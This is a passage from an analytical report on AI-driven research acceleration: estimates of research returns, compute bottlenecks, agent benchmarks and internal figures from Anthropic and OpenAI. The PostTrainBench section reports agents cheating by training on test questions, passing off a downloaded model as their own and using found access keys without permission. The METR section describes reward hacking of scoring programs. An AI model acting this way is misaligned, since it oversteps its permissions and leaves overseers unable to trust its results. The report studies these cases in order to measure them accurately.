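Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. One test compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older language model design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

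Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the largest training runs of recent years. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales account for a factor of 2,700, and all the others for a factor of 2.6. Most of the gain came from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data. On this reading, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from using these two ideas on ever larger computers.

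Excluding the algorithmic gains that depend on scale could lower the estimate of *r* drastically. The full gain, a factor of 6,930 over eleven years, is about 2.2-fold a year, while the part that doesn't depend on scale, a factor of 2.6, is about 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. With that growth rate, the full gain implies an *r* of about 0.93, and the part that doesn't depend on scale implies about 0.1. The comparison is crude because the staff figures mostly cover the years after the algorithmic gains.

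Cunningham and colleagues consider the experiments conclusive proof that the usual way of crediting algorithms for progress is wrong. Ho is more cautious because the largest test runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and the tests left out better data and later stages of training. Ho adds that AI became more capable in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which dependence on scale cannot easily explain.

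Even if past progress depended on scale, future progress might not. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that work well in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips, whether human or AI, would look for ways to get more out of the runs their chips allow. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. An AI workforce might do it much better, but we can't infer how much better from any historical estimate of *r*.

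### Can more researchers replace more chips?

If an explosion comes from software alone, labour multiplies while experimental compute stays roughly fixed, so the outcome depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either eventually holds back the whole process if it is below 1.

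Suppose that labour *L* and compute *K* matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Research output is then 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*), which equals 1 when both inputs are 1. If compute stays at 1, doubling labour raises output to 1.33 and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, but no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83, for which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Compute would still eventually stop the acceleration, but at that speed, what is now a year of software progress would take less than two weeks, so the bottleneck would do little to reassure a rival government.

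In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental price in one year. If companies shift strongly towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes.

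The first specification uses the raw amount of research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which happens when one input can replace the other. If this estimate is right, a fixed stock of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion, and the outcome depends on whether *r* is above 1.

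The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The result reverses because the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. With an elasticity below 1, a lasting explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without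 AI.

The data do not show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that year is very different, with experiments taking nine tenths of research compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but both could be invalid if it changed. The second result is especially fragile, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed at any company. The first depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

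If the elasticity is exactly 1, between the two specifications, fixed compute weakens the loop without capping it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that *r* would shrink by about two thirds, which is compute's share of research spending. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.63, and all their other central estimates would also be below 1.

Much therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. If each experiment needs a model similar to the newest one, this advantage disappears, because the company uses the same efficiency gains to make its newest model more capable. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that further research could plausibly improve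 these predictions. If AI systems became steadily better than people at making these predictions, they could ease the bottleneck without new chips.

### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates of *r* are for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. To find out, they multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

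They set the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. In past models, 1 per cent more training compute went with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index, and they assume that 1 per cent more efficiency has the same effect. This gives the third quantity a value of 6.5 on their scale. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

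1 × 6.5 × (response of research effort to capability) > 1

The response has to exceed about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. This is because gaining one point through software takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, which makes further progress about 15 per cent harder if the return is 1. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to add at least that much research effort to maintain the pace.

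The paper compares two Anthropic models to measure how far AI has come. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have required a more than ninefold uplift.

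Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, or 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research also speeds up by less than engineers do, because labour is only one of its inputs. All of this suggests that the loop is weaker than the 9 per cent figure implies.

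The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably matter more than the first. If the first eight points had brought no uplift and the last eight had brought all of it, each recent point would have brought about 19 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the uplift per point to keep rising, so the average is a poor guide to how close the loop is to the threshold today.

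The return of 1 is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They still use the threefold figure because nobody outside the companies knows what share of total research spending goes to these agents, and because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still only tripled, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 23 per cent. If effort tripled and efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent and the average uplift would already meet it.

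The value of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability in exactly the same way as more chips do, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the calibration is very loose and a first draft. They do not think the evidence can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop could be below the threshold today and still have an *r* above 1 after full automation. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.6 per cent (6.5 × 0.09). Under full automation, it would raise effort by 1 per cent. With an *r* of 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's figure for computer vision, the strength of the loop would be about 0.75 now and 1.26 after full automation, if a shortage of experiments did not hold back the larger workforce. With Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1, full automation would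 bring the loop exactly to the threshold.

### Progress on two fronts

Tadepalli does not assume full automation. In his model, acceleration requires AI systems to improve fast enough both in how much research they produce per chip and in how many kinds of research task they can do. If they only produced more per chip, the tasks that still need people would limit the pace of research. Taking over more kinds of task without producing more per chip would spread a fixed amount of AI labour across more and more tasks.

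For the first condition, he divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, as in the estimates of *r*, but gives most weight to the cost of running AI systems, which determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. The result is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the second, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes just under half of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. The result for this condition is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, although its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

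The 60 per cent figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test collection. Those tasks were chosen for a test, and the mix of short and long work in a real laboratory may be quite different.

When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely. The model also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely. His more useful result is that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with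 the fastest.

### Data and experiments that would help

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. The group also asks how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how each part is growing. With those figures, outsiders could calculate the return to research without guessing how fast research effort is growing.

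Past spending cannot show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and chips did not. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Varying labour as well would give a direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution, and using AI labour would make that cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the even cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. To assess the 15 per cent threshold, they would like a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability adds to researchers' productivity.

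The dependence on scale is harder to test. Someone would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons in much larger training runs, while also varying the data and the later stages of training. Only a handful of companies have enough chips to do this at the scale of their best models, and doing it would leave them fewer chips for building the next model.

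## Controlled tests of AI systems on research work

Estimates of *r* assume that automated researchers could do what human researchers did in the past. Researchers can check how close current systems are to this by giving them research tasks under fixed conditions and comparing their results with people's. The system tested is usually an agent, a language model running in a loop with tools that let it write code, start experiments and read the results. In some tests a program computes the score, and in others only an expert can judge the work. Agents do far better on tests scored by a program.

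### Problems with a number to improve

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, tested agents and human experts on the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

METR (2026) still describes agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Its measure of the crossing point is an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement on a problem.

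METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human labour, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the labour behind each record. It then ran six models for up to five days each, spending as much as $10,000 on a run.

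GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up when measured again. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If people could get a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

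The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them, but these produced only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. One rejected trick stopped training as soon as a check happened to reach the target. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds in data but described the agents' changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR suspects that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, which would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

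For the study's human contributors, the effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement barely changed while training speed roughly doubled, so β in Jones's equation would be close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One contributor told METR that the shortage was of ideas, not compute. That is some evidence for a software-driven explosion, but the model in this study trains in under two minutes, so experiments need little compute. Experiments at the scale of a company's best models may need a lot.

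Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, is closer to what AI companies do every day. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small raw model, a benchmark on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one chip. It used four models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools. For the human comparison, it used the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

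The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the raw models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' versions. But the raw models scored 18.1 per cent without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

Scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for one of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of it scored 36.5 per cent, and the developers' version scored 44.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79 per cent of the gap between the raw model and the developers' version. Opus 4.6 had closed about 36 per cent, but that figure is an average over all four models, so the two are only loosely comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the developers' on tool use, by 93.5 per cent to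 84 per cent, but was far behind on creative writing, at 13.6 per cent to 49.2 per cent.

The developers and the agents in this comparison had different tasks. The developers used far more computing and wanted a general-purpose model, whereas the agents optimised for one benchmark at a time. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model to submit as their own, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. When a language model acting as judge detected training on the test questions or a swapped model, the run received the raw model's score.

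### Longer engineering tasks

Tadepalli's second condition for acceleration relied on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts to estimate each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

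The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI system works, which is usually much less. The system's chance of success varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR revised the collection of tasks in January 2026 (METR 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, the figure Tadepalli used. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 per cent, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

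The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts by METR's contractors would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend could also be biased if the contractors were more skilled on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

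Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the early growth in time horizons easier to achieve, but GPT-5 was already beyond the 30-minute range in 2025, so the effect can't explain the gains since then.

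In May 2026, METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a system solves most of the longest tasks available, few tasks remain that could show where it would start to fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The tasks in the new collection are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

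Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. An agent may pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR searches for suspicious runs and has several people review them before it settles the scores. The right score for a run with cheating isn't obvious. Counting it as a pass credits the agent with work it didn't do, counting it as a failure means assuming the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, and leaving it out may remove the very tasks that would have revealed the agent's limits. Because there are few long tasks, this choice could change the measured horizon substantially.

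All of these tasks are also tidier than a job because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The contractors who attempt them have as little background as a new employee. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses companies' internal figures to argue that the horizon greatly overstates AI's ability to complete real research tasks.

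### Whole research projects

Most tests leave out research that has no numerical score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took one central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent had to answer the question and write its own paper, which one of the original paper's authors then graded as a conference reviewer would. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the grader has already spent months on the problem.

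Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, chips for experiments and open web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to a reviewing agent and to outside AI review tools.

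The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and a person had to fix only one technical fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both graders recognised their own early ideas in them.

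But the agents gave up on those ideas too easily. They tried them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, treated failure as final and moved on to something less ambitious. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its grader called this inference from a few failures "a huge leap".

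Over about fifteen rounds of feedback, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their running budget left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up progress, because developers could use its verdicts to train agents on research that has no automatic score. It isn't clear that the one they tested is reliable, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

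To check whether the harness was the problem, the group repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test one properly. It did better than the earlier run in finding real-world data to work with, but it also made no novel contribution.

The study used only two questions, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. No human researcher worked to the same six-day limit, so the results don't show that a person would have done better in that time. The agents still fell well short of a finished conference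 paper, and their unspent budgets suggest that extra days alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

An earlier system, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, had more success with reviewers. It generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Lu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Three of its manuscripts went to double-blind review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

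It is hard to know how much weight that deserves. A workshop has a lower bar than the main conference, and peer review is erratic even at the main conference. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Automated papers are also cheap to produce, so an acceptance means little unless the developer reveals how many others failed. In this case, we know that one of three papers was accepted.

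Agents did much better on a long project that came with a score. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to guide it. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A program scored each attempt by how well the strong model performed, and the agents beat a limited human baseline. Chan and colleagues count this among the cases where AI systems outdo human experts. Together with the shadow evaluations, this result suggests that a project's length matters less than whether the agent gets feedback on its progress at every step.

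### Help for human workers

A person with an AI assistant might do better than either could alone, so testing agents alone is not enough. In 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced software developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The early-2025 tools slowed the developers down, by 19 per cent according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

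Later systems are much more capable, so the slowdown is poor evidence about present tools. When METR tried to measure the effect again, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A trial will underestimate the benefit if these developers decline to take part or withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most. The new results suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them weak evidence of its size and now thinks an accurate experiment of this kind would be very difficult to run.

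The remaining evidence is people's own estimates. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported the gains of 1.4-fold to twofold that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation, but METR advises great caution in interpreting them. The developers in the 2025 study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. People who can make that mistake could also overestimate or underestimate a real speed-up.

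### From a score to a better successor

A research programme runs for months, and a bad decision in the first week may not show until the tenth. The agents in the shadow evaluations and the NanoGPT runs had at most six days. METR's November update included shorter exercises in judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

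People also chose the problem in nearly every test. The NanoGPT agents had a fixed target, and even the shadow evaluations began with a question that experts already thought worth months of their time. The AI Scientist came up with its own ideas, but the workshop's reviewers judged the finished papers, not whether the ideas were the best use of a laboratory's chips. Chan and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can help with this choice, from work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed. Choosing among existing ideas is easier than coming up with them, but it would still be valuable to a laboratory with more ideas than it has chips to test.

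The feedback loop also requires that the improvements agents find make the next agent better at research. PostTrainBench doesn't test this, because the models that agents train in it are far too small to do research. Scores may also rise because agents have practiced on similar tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train agents on them directly, and lists several harnesses built to raise PostTrainBench scores. An agent that improves in this way might be a better researcher in general, or only better at this kind of task. The latter would be the narrow progress that Cunningham and colleagues warn about, although post-training is a real part of building AI systems.

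Small improvements sometimes spread. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training that many other developers have since adopted. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought their changes were less useful for other models.

A few experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps new versions according to their scores on coding benchmarks. It improves the program around the language model while parts of the search stay fixed, so it resembles the fast loops that Ord expects to run out of improvements quickly. In a similar test on a small scale, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from their pilot runs and told it to improve the research agents' harness. It made sweeping changes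 based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

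## Measurements inside the AI companies

AI companies can watch AI systems do real research in the laboratories where a feedback loop would begin. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a growing number of figures about this work, and Google published a few. Most of these figures measure how much work AI systems do or how often they succeed. Estimating the rate of AI progress from them requires several assumptions, and the companies choose what to measure and what to release.

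### Code, and who leads the work

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. The company counts the lines it can trace to Claude, which probably understates Claude's share a little because the tracing has gaps and other software produced some of the remaining lines.

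*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. This share isn't comparable with one from a company that mainly builds AI models, because Google has many other products.

Neither share measures how much labour AI saves. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic didn't gain four years of research from this, because without Claude it would hardly have spent four years of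 an engineer's time on those errors.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses an Epoch AI scale described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with no human involvement.

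Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for making such ratings and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

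The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may be more abrupt than the change in Claude's abilities. A task enters the count only when it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4, so a modest improvement could move many tasks across at once. At least 64 per cent of the work is now at AL3, one level below, so the index could jump again. The figure also depends on how Anthropic divides up and weights its work. If a project consists of a hundred small tasks and one decision about whether to pursue it, Claude could lead all the small tasks while the person making that decision still determined what the laboratory learned.

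### Tests of speed and judgement

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world gain in training speed, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Human contributors had already spent about two years speeding up the NanoGPT speedrun code, for example, and Claude Opus 4.8 could make it only about 1.5 per cent faster.

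A similar caution applies to the work on weak-to-strong supervision by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic also cites. The work measures how much of the gap is closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But their solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and an improvement has to work at that size before it can help build a better successor.

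Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It chose the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

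This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A second researcher of equal skill would probably also have beaten the first on these moments. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in five had room for improvement, a model that won 64 per cent of those comparisons and 20 per cent of the rest would win about 29 per cent overall. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

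### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

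OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that researchers give to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

These intervention figures give some support to Naam's argument that METR's time horizon overstates what AI can do in real research. If real research were as tidy as METR's tasks, the best agents of 2026 should have needed less help with half a day's work. But the comparison is loose, because the models changed over the six months the figures cover and a single short correction counts as an intervention.

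OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures all measure what goes into the research, as does the hundredfold rise in the share of research computing that goes to coding agents, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. An agent's use counts the same whether it succeeds or fails.

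Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments each, with a record in August, but this may be because the company has far more chips than it had in 2025. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to make up the difference. These declines may be better evidence than the experiment counts that agents are helping. They suggest that agents have removed one obstacle to research, but they don't show how much faster research goes as a result.

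### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the work on a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The faster part now takes 6 days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the automated part took no time, the project would still take 40 days and go only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

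After the tenfold speed-up, the unchanged work takes up 87 per cent of the project's time, so further improvements to the automated part save little time. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it.

By the same arithmetic, if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the part it leads. The index doesn't measure how long anything takes, so the 26 per cent can't be read as a speed.

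In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams to try to measure how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate it. METR (2026) also found that a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

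AI progress also depends on chips, so even an accurate figure for staff uplift would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace through staff productivity would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a fortyfold uplift, which it describes as very hard to believe. Its guess is that speeding up everyone's work fivefold would be enough to double the pace.

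If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. Two people could therefore accept the same survey result and still disagree about whether AI progress had nearly doubled. This is the same dispute about whether labour can replace chips, and company data haven't settled it.

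### Has the pace doubled?

A more direct approach is to compare how fast new models improve with the earlier trend. Anthropic does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the result depends on where the new trend begins. After Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic calculated that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

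In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* collects later estimates, which have risen gradually. Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in a later document for Haiku, a smaller model.

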